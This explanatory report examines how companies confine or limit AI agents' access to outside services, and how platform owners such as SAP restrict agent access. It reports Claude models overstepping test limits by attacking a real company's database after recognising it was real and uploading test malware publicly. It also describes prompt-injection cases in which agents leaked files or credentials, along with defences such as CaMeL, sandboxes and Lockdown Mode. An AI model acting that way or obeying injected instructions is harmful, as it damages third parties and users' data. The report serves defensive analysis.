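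The danger to outsiders is greater when an agent can break into computers. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. GovTech reported that the testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company had left a connection open.

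In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. Over four runs, it obtained credentials and opened a database containing several hundred rows of live data, and it continued after recognising the system was real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malware it had written for the test to a public download site. In the hour or so that the file was there, 15 systems downloaded it, including one at a security company that routinely analyses such files.

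Testers had told these models to attack something, so the incidents don't indicate how often an invoice agent would harm a stranger. They do show that telling a model it has no internet access is no substitute for blocking the connection. The first case is also a reason not to rely on the model to stop at the boundary by itself, since Opus 4.7 had worked out that it was attacking a real system.

Trust in a boundary can also lead people to remove other safeguards. An exercise in which a model attacks a fictional company seems harmless as long as the model can't reach a real one. Stripe runs its coding agents without confirmation prompts for a similar reason. This is sensible if the network restrictions work, but if they fail, the company has a connected agent with fewer controls than it would have given an agent it meant to connect.

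A boundary can also fail because a model finds a way through it. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has disclosed that several of its models broke out of an isolated test environment. Agents that check invoices have no obvious reason to try to break out, but the models that run them may have the same skills. The more capable the model, the less a company can assume that an untested network setting will contain it.

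### What the cases can't measure

These cases show how harm can happen, but not how often. The public learns of a breach when customers lose data or an exchange loses billions. A company that finds 20 unexplained pumps in its ledger will probably correct the entry and tell nobody. Public cases therefore tend to overstate the share of harm that comes from outside. EchoLeak is weaker evidence of actual harm, because researchers found it before anyone is known to have lost data.

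Measuring the benefit of confinement would require incident rates for similar agents with and without outside connections, which the surveys of agent incidents don't provide. Even that comparison could mislead, because companies may connect only the agents they already trust, which would make connected agents look safer than they are. Connected agents also do more work, so a fair measure would count incidents per task rather than per company. And because confined agents leave some tasks to people, it would have to include the mistakes people make on those tasks.

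The effects in the table follow from how each kind of harm happens and assume that the company enforces the boundary on its network.

| Risk | Effect of confinement | What the effect depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions on live websites and in outside tools | Removed | The agent reads nothing live from outside |
| Data theft through prompt injection | Removed | No channel leads out, including links and images in the agent's answers |
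| Theft of access tokens held by outside services | Removed for services the company does not connect | The company treats the vendor's product as external |
| Harm to other organisations | Reduced | The boundary holds, and the company's own systems don't pass errors on to suppliers or customers |
| Fraud through hidden instructions | Reduced | Emails, tickets and imported files can still carry them |
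| Break-ins through flaws in rented business software | Unchanged | The company needs this software with or without agents |
| Exposure of data through wrong internal permissions | Unchanged | Correct permissions on files and records |
| Misuse by employees or through their hijacked computers | Unchanged | Narrow permissions and approval by a second person |
| An agent exceeding its task in company records | Unchanged | Narrow permissions and checks on changes |

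## Ways to connect agents to outside services under limits

To fetch a missing delivery note, the manufacturer's agent only needs to read one page on one website. A company can grant roughly that much access by limiting which services the agent reaches, whether it can write to them, which requests get through and which employees can use the connection. It can also combine these limits, which gives it many options between agent (b), which never sees a supplier's portal, and agent (d), which can log in, comment and pay.

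### Approved lists, stored pages and read-only links

Most companies in the EMA survey limited agents' MCP connections to an approved list of outside services. But an approved service may do more than the company intended.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a case involving Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, which needs access to Anthropic's servers. A malicious file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the approved list. Anthropic now blocks requests that carry any credential other than the session's own, and it treats approval of an address as approval of every function at that address. If the manufacturer approves a file-sharing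 site so that its agent can download delivery notes, it may also be approving uploads to any account on that site.

Services also change after a company approves them. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that an update may add a write action to a read-only connector, and advises companies to block new actions until someone has reviewed them. It also recommends testing connectors together, because one that reads private records and one that sends messages can leak data when combined.

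Another option is to give the agent stored copies of web pages. A request for a stored copy never reaches the website, so it can't carry stolen data there. However, stored copies can be out of date, and models without search lose the most accuracy on recent facts. A stored news page would not mention a supplier that went bankrupt this morning. A public store of web pages would also not contain a delivery note behind a login.

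A read-only link to the portal would let the agent read the note but not file disputes or make payments. It would protect less well against leaks, because even a look-up sends data out. If a hidden instruction made the agent type a competitor's prices into the portal's search box, the supplier could read them in its records.

### Gateways, roles and shared rules

A gateway like the one recommended for scientific instruments can also check an agent's requests to outside services. It can let the agent download delivery notes from a portal but not post comments there. OpenAI recommends that companies record who started each task, which agent acted, what it did and where, who approved it, and what changed as a result.

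Logs are more useful for investigating a theft than for noticing one, because a deceived agent's requests look authorised. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what a tool returns before it reaches the model, although this adds delay and misses some attacks. A gateway can also have flaws. In the Cowork case, the filter Anthropic had built itself failed, while the widely used isolation software around it did not.

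Even a gateway that checks every vendor and amount can allow the wrong action. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice agent that tries to renew an expiring document-signing subscription so it can keep working. The vendor and price may both comply with the rules, but nobody asked the agent to sign a contract. OpenAI recommends tying permissions to the task and requiring separate approval for any new commitment. It also advises companies to issue credentials that expire quickly and work for only one task, which would make stolen tokens like those in the Salesloft breach less useful.

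Companies can vary access by user as well as by task. The manufacturer could let its buyers' agent search the web while its finance agent reads only two portals. Anthropic argues that isolation should be stricter where users are less able to judge what an agent is about to do. An accounts clerk, for example, shouldn't have to work out whether a command is dangerous, which a developer can usually do.

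The manufacturer sets all these limits itself. Under federated governance, it and its suppliers would also agree on rules for each other's agents, such as how an agent proves whom it represents and who pays for a mistaken order. Reid and colleagues identify the drawback as a loss of unilateral reach, meaning that no single organisation can inspect or stop every agent in the system. If a supplier's agent misreports a delivery, the manufacturer can block it or complain under the rules, but it can't examine the agent or correct its instructions. The firms' interests may also conflict, since the supplier gains if the manufacturer pays for 120 pumps. Where a platform owner such as SAP endorses only certain routes for agents, the manufacturer may not be able to choose its own gateway.

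### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode is an optional setting in ChatGPT that combines several of these limits. OpenAI launched it on 13 February 2026 for people whom attackers are especially likely to target, such as executives and security teams. It aims to block the last step of data theft through prompt injection, when the data leaves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) and the help page OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, it has these effects:

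- Web browsing uses only stored pages, so search results may be old or missing.
- Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources, is off.
- Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks itself, is off.
- ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web and may not display images in ordinary answers.
- ChatGPT can't download files to analyse them.
- Users can't allow code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing space, to use the network.
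- On personal accounts and Business accounts that customers set up themselves, ChatGPT loses live access to outside services, along with write actions that conflict with the protections. Its shopping agents and personal-finance feature stop working.

Users can still upload files, generate images, share conversations and use ChatGPT's memory. The setting does not change whether OpenAI may train models on their conversations.

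Lockdown Mode uses fixed rules. Software outside the model blocks forbidden requests, even if an attacker has persuaded the model to send them. OpenAI completely disables some features whose safety it can't guarantee in this way. Repeated attempts can get past a filter, but they don't help against a disabled feature. Fixed rules protect only the routes their designers have covered, however. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that security researchers had found a way around Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI then fixed.

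OpenAI at first offered Lockdown Mode only on ChatGPT's plans for large organisations, schools, teachers and healthcare providers. In June 2026, it began extending the mode to personal accounts and self-service Business accounts, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Millions of Eligible Users* lists the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans among them. Availability still depends on the account and its administrator's settings. Individuals can turn the mode on in their security settings and off for a single chat. In a workspace that an organisation manages, an administrator assigns people to a Lockdown Mode role, whose restrictions override any permissions from their other roles.

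Administrators of these workspaces also decide which apps remain available, and a poor choice can reopen a way out. OpenAI classes some combinations as high risk and others as medium risk:

| Access for users in Lockdown Mode | OpenAI's rating |
|---|---|
| Reading or writing through an untrusted app | High |
| Writing through a trusted app when outsiders might see the result | High |
| Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Medium |
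| Reading through a trusted app | Medium |
| Reading from an index that administrators manage | Medium |

OpenAI lists no low-risk category. A comment on a supplier's portal would be high risk even if the manufacturer trusted the portal, because the supplier can read the comment.

OpenAI warns that data could still leave through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques. Hidden instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can still make an answer wrong. The setting does not affect network access in Codex, so a company has to restrict its coding agents separately.

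For the invoice job, Lockdown Mode is closer to confinement than to limited access. ChatGPT could compare a delivery note with an order if a clerk uploaded both, but it could not browse the portal for the note. An administrator would have to enable an app to retrieve it.

### Elevated Risk labels

OpenAI introduced Elevated Risk labels alongside Lockdown Mode. The labels appear on certain network-connected features of ChatGPT, the Atlas browser and Codex whose risks, mainly prompt injection, the industry has not yet fully addressed. When a developer gives Codex internet access, for example, the settings page shows the label and explains the risk. The developer can then limit the agent to certain websites and types of request.

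The label doesn't block anything. OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* states that labelled features fall outside the company's standard representations and warranties, so a customer that turns one on accepts more of the risk itself. OpenAI plans to remove a label once it judges that safeguards have reduced the risk enough for general use. The labels are a rough public record of which connections OpenAI considers unsafe by default, although OpenAI also sells the features it is judging.

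### Meta's Rule of Two

Lockdown Mode removes the same features for everyone who uses it. A company that builds its own agents can instead choose what each one gives up. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a way to choose, which Meta based partly on Willison's three conditions for data theft. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs;
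- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should run only if a person approves its actions or the company has another reliable way to check them.

Property C is broader than Willison's condition about outside channels because it includes any change the agent makes. Agent (c) therefore breaks the Rule of Two, which covers fraud as well as data theft. Agent (b) may break it too, because clerks copy suppliers' text into the ledger. The internal coding agent in Meta's example has properties B and C, and stays within the rule by filtering its data by author.

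The rule also allows an agent to use the open web freely if it has no private data. Meta's example is a research assistant that visits any website and fills in forms, but runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins. The manufacturer could use such an agent to check whether a supplier has gone bankrupt, revealing little more than the supplier's name. This agent would not be especially dangerous to the company, even though it would not be confined to company-owned systems.

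An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For example, it might research a question on the web, then lose its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. That ability has to stay off for the rest of the session, because otherwise the agent could send out what it had read in those systems.

Meta does not present the rule as complete. The rule does not prevent ordinary mistakes or excessive permissions, and an agent that satisfies it can still give a false answer because of a hidden instruction. Some useful agents also don't fit the rule. For example, an agent meant to work in the background all night loses much of its usefulness if it has to stop and ask for approval.

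### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, lets an agent have all three properties but prevents untrusted text from choosing its actions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it splits the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that sets out every step. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each tool call against the company's security policies before making it.

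Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to flag differences between this week's emailed bills and the ledger. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the emails, has the quarantined model extract each amount, compares it with the ledger and flags mismatches. The program has no approval step, and an email containing "mark this bill as approved" does not add one, because the privileged model did not have access to the email when it wrote the program.

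The email can still contain false information. If it gives a false quantity, the quarantined model will pass that on, and the program may take a different branch. Security policies, which the company has to write, are meant to limit such harm, for example by blocking any payment that does not match a purchase order.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, with comparable task performance. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured a larger performance loss when several agents worked together. They used AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates industrial maintenance questions (such as which sensors on a cooling unit could reveal an overheating compressor) to four specialist agents. On 112 tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and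 by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Most failures occurred because the program must be written before the agent sees any data. An ordinary agent that gets an unexpected result can try another tool, but a CaMeL agent can only follow the branches already in its program. In some runs, a specialist couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued as if the dates matched.

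To measure security, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks against each model under each defence:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
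| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration where every agent ran CaMeL, one agent retrieved job applicants' details from a database that contained a hidden instruction. A second agent summarised the details and asked a third to send the summary to a colleague. The third agent received the summary as part of its instructions, so it obeyed the hidden text and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Multi-CaMeL, the improved version, sends instructions and data through separate channels and records where the data came from. It lowered success on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

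For the strongest models, this test shows CaMeL's drawbacks more clearly than its benefit. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that these attacks may be too weak, because attackers who could adapt succeeded against every leading model tested in a large competition. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection does not depend on the model recognising an attack.

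It also seems to lose fewer tasks as models improve, since better models write plans that anticipate more of what could happen. In the *p*^*k* model, by contrast, confinement loses more tasks as agents become more reliable, because the boundary blocks more tasks that they would otherwise have finished. Even a model that plans for a missing delivery note can't open a portal that the company has blocked.

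A company that builds a simplified version of CaMeL may not get the original's results. *INFUSE* (2026) tested five models with a control that, like CaMeL, based its policies only on the user's request, but applied them only to the commands an agent was about to run. The control left the attack success rate roughly unchanged. Progent, a second system that enforces detailed limits on an agent's privileges, reduced useful task completion by 64% to 75% in three of the four models with usable results. Both systems were adapted for agents that run commands, so the results don't show that the original designs fail.

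*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a screen. The privileged model writes the whole plan in advance, a quarantined model interprets the screenshots, and the run stops if a separate check detects an attack. Such an agent could in principle use a supplier portal that has no API. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds a way to verify rules about the order of an agent's actions before the agent runs.

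### When a boundary makes an agent more useful

The designs so far trade some usefulness for security. A sandbox can increase both, because an agent that can do little damage needs less supervision.

Claude Code originally asked for permission before most actions. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests accumulated. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox that restricts which folders the agent's commands can change and which servers they can contact. Commands run without approval within those limits, and the user decides whether to allow anything outside them. Both restrictions are necessary because a tricked agent could send out any secret it can read if its network access were unrestricted, or alter the system to escape the sandbox if it could change any folder.

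Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%, a figure from internal use that it first published in October 2025. That would leave 16 of every 100 requests. If users would have refused seven of the original 100, and all seven were among the 16 left, they would now refuse 44% of the requests they saw and have a much better reason to read each one. This is only an illustration, since the 84% and 7% figures may come from different groups of users and nobody has reported which requests disappeared.

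Fewer interruptions do not prove that the agent completes more work or causes less harm. Anthropic has not published a comparison of finished tasks with and without the sandbox. Still, Stripe removed confirmation prompts from its isolated coding agents, which also suggests that isolation can reduce the need for interruptions. Anthropic similarly observes that a company can deploy an agent that can only read a database far more widely than one that can change a live system.

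According to Anthropic, the built-in sandbox covers commands but not connectors or the agent's own file tools, which a company has to isolate separately. The agent can still leak what it reads through any network access it is allowed. Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Claude Cowork originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine, where companies' security software could not monitor it. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that these logs don't replace live monitoring.

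One of Anthropic's internal exercises shows why the boundary is worth these drawbacks. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that told it to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the prompt came from a legitimate user, a filter for outsiders' text would not have caught it. Blocking access to the credentials folder and the outside address would have stopped the theft.

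These benefits depend on whether the task can be done in a sandbox. The manufacturer could let its agent correct a copy of the ledger overnight and have a clerk review the changes in the morning. It can't do the same with a bank transfer, because a payment made in a sandbox doesn't move any money.

### What governments recommend

Two sets of official guidance from 2026 favour gradual limits over a single choice between confined and open agents. Under Singapore's framework, from IMDA, organisations should assess and limit risks before deployment, including by limiting an agent's tools and outside connections. They should also keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. A company following the framework could connect the invoice agent to a portal if it restricted the agent's permissions and decided which actions required a person's approval.

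On 1 May, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published stricter guidance. The agencies restrict agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and they tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices and standards mature. Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* quotes a passage in which the agencies put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

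Ranking the agent's actions by how easily they can be reversed gives a different order from ranking them by who owns the system. A clerk can correct a wrong ledger entry, but recovering a payment is harder, and disclosing a competitor's prices to a supplier can't be undone. By the standard of reversibility, the manufacturer should consider what its agent reads before connecting it to a portal, even if the link is read-only.

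### What each arrangement demands

Published figures cover task success and permission requests, but not staff hours or money, so the table compares costs only in general terms.

| Arrangement | Loss of usefulness | Work and expertise required |
|---|---|---|
| Approved list | No access to unlisted services | Someone to review each service and its updates |
| Stored web pages | No very recent facts or pages behind logins | Little if a vendor maintains the store |
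| Read-only link | No outside actions | Correct permissions at the outside service |
| Gateway | Some delay and wrongly blocked requests | Engineers to run it and staff to respond to alerts |
| Separate roles | Depends on the role | Administrators to keep roles and permissions current |
| Shared rules between firms | Limited to participating firms | Legal and technical agreement, and a way to settle disputes |
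| Lockdown Mode | No agent mode, deep research or live browsing | A setting for individuals; app-by-app decisions for administrators |
| Rule of Two | One of three properties, or the freedom to run unsupervised | Developers who can trace where data comes from and goes |
| CaMeL | 13 to 22 points of task success in one multi-agent test | Engineers to run two models, describe each tool's output in advance and write policies |
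| Sandbox | No access outside its limits without permission | Little for the built-in version, but users must understand commands; a full virtual machine takes longer to start |

The easiest arrangements to set up are also the least selective. A small manufacturer can turn on Lockdown Mode in a minute, but it loses agent features it might have wanted for supplier portals. Letting agent (d) download delivery notes without leaking prices requires people who can configure a gateway, test combinations of tools and revoke credentials during an incident. OpenAI also warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can lead employees to use less governed tools. A company with a security team therefore has more options between confined and open than a company without one.

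## Who controls access to business systems and who gains

Putting an agent behind a gateway works only if the systems on the other side accept the agent's requests. If the manufacturer rents its ledger, the vendor can refuse those requests, even though the ledger counts as an owned system. Such a vendor is a platform owner, meaning that its software holds other firms' business data and it sets the terms on which agents may reach that data. Many platform owners also sell agents, so one that admits only its own agents, or agents it has endorsed, may be protecting its customers, its sales or both.

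### How a security rule can raise rivals' costs

Suppose the manufacturer can choose between two agents to check its invoices. An independent vendor's agent costs 10 cents per invoice and saves 50 cents of a clerk's time, a net benefit of 40 cents. The platform owner's agent costs 12 cents and saves 45 cents, a net benefit of 33 cents, so the manufacturer would choose the independent agent.

Now the platform owner starts charging outside agents 2 cents per request. Each invoice takes four requests, which adds up to 8 cents. The independent agent's net benefit falls to 32 cents, so the manufacturer switches to the platform owner's agent, even though it is worse. The platform owner wins the sale without improving its product, cutting its price or collecting the fee.

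Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. A platform owner can also do it with a slower connection, a compulsory extra step or an unclear rule. An unclear rule hurts rivals because buyers have to allow for the chance that an outside agent will stop working halfway through a three-year contract. The restriction also helps the platform owner keep customers. Once the manufacturer has built its approval rules around the owner's agent, moving the ledger to another vendor means rebuilding those rules too.

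The same fee could also be fair. If every request costs the platform owner 2 cents to serve, its own agent causes that cost as well, and the rival is at a disadvantage only if the platform owner's agent doesn't pay. Four questions help to tell protection from exclusion:

- **Equal terms:** do the platform owner's own agents face the same limits, checks and charges?
- **Published criteria:** can a developer find out in advance what an agent must do to get access?
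- **Less restrictive alternatives:** would a narrower rule, such as a cap on requests, prevent the same harm?
- **Pricing:** do charges follow the cost of serving and securing requests, and can customers see them before they commit?

Unequal treatment doesn't prove that a platform owner is shutting out competitors, because the owner has tested its own agents and may know nothing about other companies' agents. MSD keeps vendors' agents inside their own ecosystems for roughly the same reason. But MSD was deciding only for itself, while a platform owner's restrictions apply to all its customers.

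### What SAP prohibits

The clearest case involves SAP, a German company that sells enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, in which large companies keep their accounts, purchasing, stock and personnel records. SAP published a new *API Policy* on 27 April 2026. Section 2.2.2 prohibits anyone from connecting SAP's APIs to generative AI, or to AI that acts with full or partial autonomy, if the AI can "plan, select, or execute sequences of API calls". It also prohibits scraping and large-scale extraction or copying of data. Both prohibitions exempt architectures, data services and pathways that SAP has endorsed and "expressly identified" for the purpose.

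CustomerThink's *SAP Draws a Perimeter around Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this clause applies to a kind of behaviour, not to AI as such. An ordinary program may still send the same three requests every night. The clause also doesn't cover a chatbot that explains a report a clerk has pasted in, because the chatbot never uses an API. It does cover an agent that decides which request to send next.

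That includes agents with very little power. Agent (a) only looks things up in the manufacturer's own ledger, but because it plans its searches, the manufacturer would need an endorsed route for it if the ledger ran on SAP's software. So even if a company confines an agent to systems the company governs, the software vendor can still block the agent's access.

SAP may monitor API use and can throttle, suspend or end access if a customer breaks the rules. Customers may keep the code they wrote, but they may not use it to get around the restrictions on agents and mass copying. According to Hunton's *SAP’s New API Policy Raises New Compliance and Continuity Risks*, the policy states that it is part of the documentation for the SAP products it accompanies, so it is more than advice.

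### The endorsed routes

SAP offers outside agents two main routes, and a third for bulk data.

| Route | How it works | What the outside agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for passing tasks between agents | The outside agent hands its request to an agent from Joule, SAP's own AI product, which works out the steps and carries them out | SAP's business context as well as the data |
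| MCP Gateway | SAP's software turns selected APIs into tools, checks who is calling, limits traffic and keeps logs | The data and functions behind those APIs |
| Business Data Cloud | Other software reads shared data for analysis | Data only |

The business context in the first row comes largely from SAP's Knowledge Graph, a map of how records in different departments are related. An agent could use it to find that a purchase order, a delivery and an invoice all concern the same 120 pumps.

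SAP has given different accounts of how agents can connect to its systems. Its chief customer officer, Thomas Saueressig, told Techzine (2026) at the company's Sapphire conference in May that A2A through Joule was the only way in for agents. In a presentation explaining the policy, SAP denies that customers must use Joule and says they can connect any AI platform through an endorsed design that uses A2A or MCP. The two statements are compatible if Saueressig meant access to the business context. According to Techzine, the MCP Gateway provides the same data that customers could previously get from a direct API call, but without the Knowledge Graph.

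When a request goes through Joule, two models have to interpret it. Techzine calls this double inference and argues that it doubles both delay and cost. The second model can also introduce errors. If the outside agent and the Joule agent each understood 98% of requests correctly and their mistakes were independent, about 40 of every 1,000 requests would go wrong instead of 20. The Joule agent's knowledge of the business might well reduce its own errors or catch some of the outside agent's, so the increase could be smaller, or errors could even fall. Neither side has published a test.

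### SAP's reasons

SAP's first reason is the load on its systems. It reports that automated AI traffic is growing several times faster than human activity and arrives in unpredictable bursts that its APIs were not built to handle. Many customers share SAP's cloud servers, so one customer's agent could slow the service for others. The concern is reasonable, but SAP's evidence supports the second half of the clause better than the first. Its presentation shows AI bots collecting data in bursts for training and grounding (giving a model facts to draw on). An invoice agent that logs in as the manufacturer and looks up one order at a time creates a different kind of traffic, which a cap on requests could control.

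The second reason is security. SAP warns of "shadow agents" that get past companies' defences, and of attacks on the software that connects AI to other systems. The Salesloft breach, which exploited an outside AI product's connections, supports this concern. A gateway that identifies each agent and issues narrow credentials would help protect against such attacks. Sending requests through a second model is a weaker protection. If a supplier's email has tricked an outside agent into approving a false bill, the agent can ask Joule to approve it, and the request will look like any other.

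SAP also wants to protect its intellectual property. It distinguishes customers' data, which belongs to them, from the logic and structures its software uses to process that data. This is a reasonable ground for closing undocumented interfaces, including those that outsiders discovered by reverse engineering. But it doesn't explain why an ordinary program may call a published API when an agent may not, because the API exposes the same information to both.

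Saueressig's own advice shows how awkward this distinction can be. He told Techzine that companies should handle fixed, rule-based processes with standard automation through the public APIs, not with an agent. Techzine's example is a disputed credit card charge, which a bank must process the same way every time. Ordinary software can call SAP's APIs in the prescribed order when a clerk presses a button, but the policy forbids an outside agent from starting the identical process, even though the load and the data are the same. The difference is that a model triggers the process, which matters for security but could be dealt with by requiring a person's approval.

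### The objections

Forrester's *SAP Is Attempting To Become The Gatekeeper Of Enterprise AI* (2026) makes the commercial case against the policy. Forrester, a research firm that advises technology buyers, argues that SAP is closing its platform because its own AI products are losing. As evidence, it contrasts SAP's decision to give Joule Studio away until the end of 2026 with Microsoft's growth from 15 million to more than 20 million paid Copilot seats in one quarter. Its article lists four things that SAP had left open in May:

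- whether existing integrations could continue;
- how much data counts as "large-scale" extraction;
- what SAP's AI services would cost in 2027;
- how quickly SAP would publish new APIs when customers needed them.

The evidence on motive is suggestive at best. A company might give a product away because nobody wants it, or because it wants people to try something new. Usage figures don't establish the motive either. Techzine cites a survey by DSAG, the association of German-speaking SAP users, in which 3% of SAP customers had Joule in production, while 77% of those active in AI used Microsoft Copilot. Saueressig replied that fewer than 100 organisations had taken part, and that 68% of Fortune 500 customers use SAP's AI, though this figure includes older features besides Joule. The survey also doesn't support Techzine's conclusion that SAP has cut off the tools that the other 97% use, because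 a customer without Joule may have no AI tools at all.

Techzine's better argument is that customers would choose Joule freely if it were as valuable as SAP believes, so SAP would not need to forbid the alternative. This is persuasive about the context layer, but it doesn't address the concern about load, because customers may still freely choose an agent that overwhelms a shared server.

The user group, DSAG, has a narrower complaint. Board member Michael Bloch told E3 Magazine that it was still unclear how the policy fits into customers' contracts, and called this unacceptable. Customers need to know whether an updated policy changes the terms of licences they have already paid for.

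CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, invokes the EU Data Act, most of which has applied since September 2025. The act gives cloud customers the right to switch providers and take their data with them. Providers of rented software must offer open interfaces for this, free and on equal terms, and some of the same duties apply when a customer runs two services side by side. This helps a manufacturer that wants to copy its invoices into a competing product. It is much less clear that the act requires SAP to let an outside agent approve an invoice inside SAP's software, because approving an invoice doesn't transfer data.

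On the four questions, SAP's policy comes out as follows:

| Question | SAP's terms | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal terms | Techzine reports that SAP uses MCP internally for Joule but limits it for outsiders | Unequal for business context |
| Published criteria | SAP publishes reference designs and some rate limits, but Forrester found no threshold for large-scale extraction | Partly met |
| Less restrictive alternatives | Request caps, narrow credentials and logs could address most of the stated risks, and the MCP Gateway already combines them | Available, so the case for requiring Joule is weak |
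| Pricing | Joule Studio and A2A are free until 31 December 2026, and the MCP Gateway charges for use | Favours Joule in 2026; Forrester found no published prices for 2027 |

The free offer and the charge in the last row together push customers towards SAP's own agents. SAP has charged for indirect access before. In 2017, a British court found the drinks company Diageo liable for further licence fees because staff had reached SAP data through Salesforce. Techzine values the dispute at more than £54 million. SAP introduced a new pricing model for indirect access in 2018.

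### What has changed since April

SAP has softened the policy mostly by explaining it. In its presentation, SAP says the policy should not affect existing integrations that use published APIs for their documented purpose. It also says that there are no automatic blocks and that it will discuss a customer's case before restricting anything. DSAG has also heard that existing integrations are safe. A speaker at a webinar on 30 June said the policy is "not about shutting doors", according to *SAP API Policy Overview* (2026) by ASUG, the user group for the Americas.

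These assurances partly answer Forrester's question about existing integrations. But SAP (2026) says it may update its list of frequently asked questions, and the right to suspend access is in the policy itself. A customer who wants to rely on the assurances would need them in the contract.

The one technical block is on ODP-RFC, an interface that many companies used to copy data out of SAP in bulk. SAP calls it the only prohibited interface so far. On 9 June, SAP was due to ship a security patch that stops other companies' products from using it. Forrester warned that a manufacturer feeding SAP finance data into Microsoft's analytics software through ODP-RFC would lose the connection on that date. But SAP said customers who depended on the interface could plan a replacement with its help before installing the patch, and a temporary opt-out runs until 31 December 2026.

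The patch does not affect agents that call published APIs. SAP relies on its contract and monitoring to restrict those agents. Forrester expected the endorsed alternative, A2A access for outside agents, to become generally available only in the last quarter of 2026, months after SAP had prohibited direct access.

### What the German cartel office decided

On 30 July 2026, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, decided not to open abuse proceedings against SAP. The authority was considering a different question from the policy on agents, so its decision is not an approval of that policy.

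Its inquiry followed a complaint by Celonis, a German company that sells process mining software, which uses a company's records to reconstruct how work really moves through it, for example to find where invoices get stuck. Celonis needs large amounts of SAP data for this, and SAP sells a competing product, Signavio. According to Jones Day's *SAP secures closure of abuse of dominance investigation by German FCO* (2026), written by SAP's own lawyers, Celonis alleged that SAP impeded other companies in extracting data from its ERP systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Cartel Office closed preliminary investigation into SAP* (2026) also says the inquiry concerned restricted access to ERP data. The case number it lists suggests that the file dates from 2025, before the new policy existed.

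SAP's *Statement on the Decision of the German Federal Cartel Office* reports the authority's findings that customers and partners have sufficient permissible ways to extract data from SAP systems and use it in other providers' products, and that SAP offers lawful licences for process mining, including some that don't require Signavio. The statement adds that the API policy does not restrict these ways of extracting data, but it is unclear whether this is the authority's view or SAP's. Neither finding concerns agents that plan a series of requests or change records.

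For the invoice job, the right to extract data would let the manufacturer copy its ledger every night and have any agent compare the copy with suppliers' bills. But the agent would work from yesterday's figures and could not mark a bill as approved. A company can therefore have full access to its data and still depend on SAP's terms to get work done with it.

The decision also has limited force. Crofts (2026), in *SAP sees German watchdog drop probe into data-access terms*, reports that the inquiry was preliminary and that the office found no evidence of unlawful restriction but will keep monitoring the market. The office has not ruled out a later case about agents.

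Celonis's lawsuit against SAP, filed in the United States in March 2025, is continuing. Techzine's *SAP and Celonis enter stipulation while litigation continues* reports an interim agreement under which SAP will not charge customers extra or require further licences for using Celonis's data extractor. In return, Celonis withdrew its request for a preliminary injunction. The court later dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed, and both companies welcomed the ruling, according to PYMNTS. The European Commission has a separate case about SAP's maintenance and support terms, which does not directly concern agents.

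### Salesforce, ServiceNow and Microsoft

Other platform owners have chosen to admit outside agents. In April 2026, Salesforce announced Headless 360, which Techzine describes as opening all of a customer's data, workflows and actions to outside software, with more than 60 new MCP tools. In May, ServiceNow, which sells software for running IT and office processes, followed with Action Fabric, which lets any agent start a company's existing workflows and approval chains.

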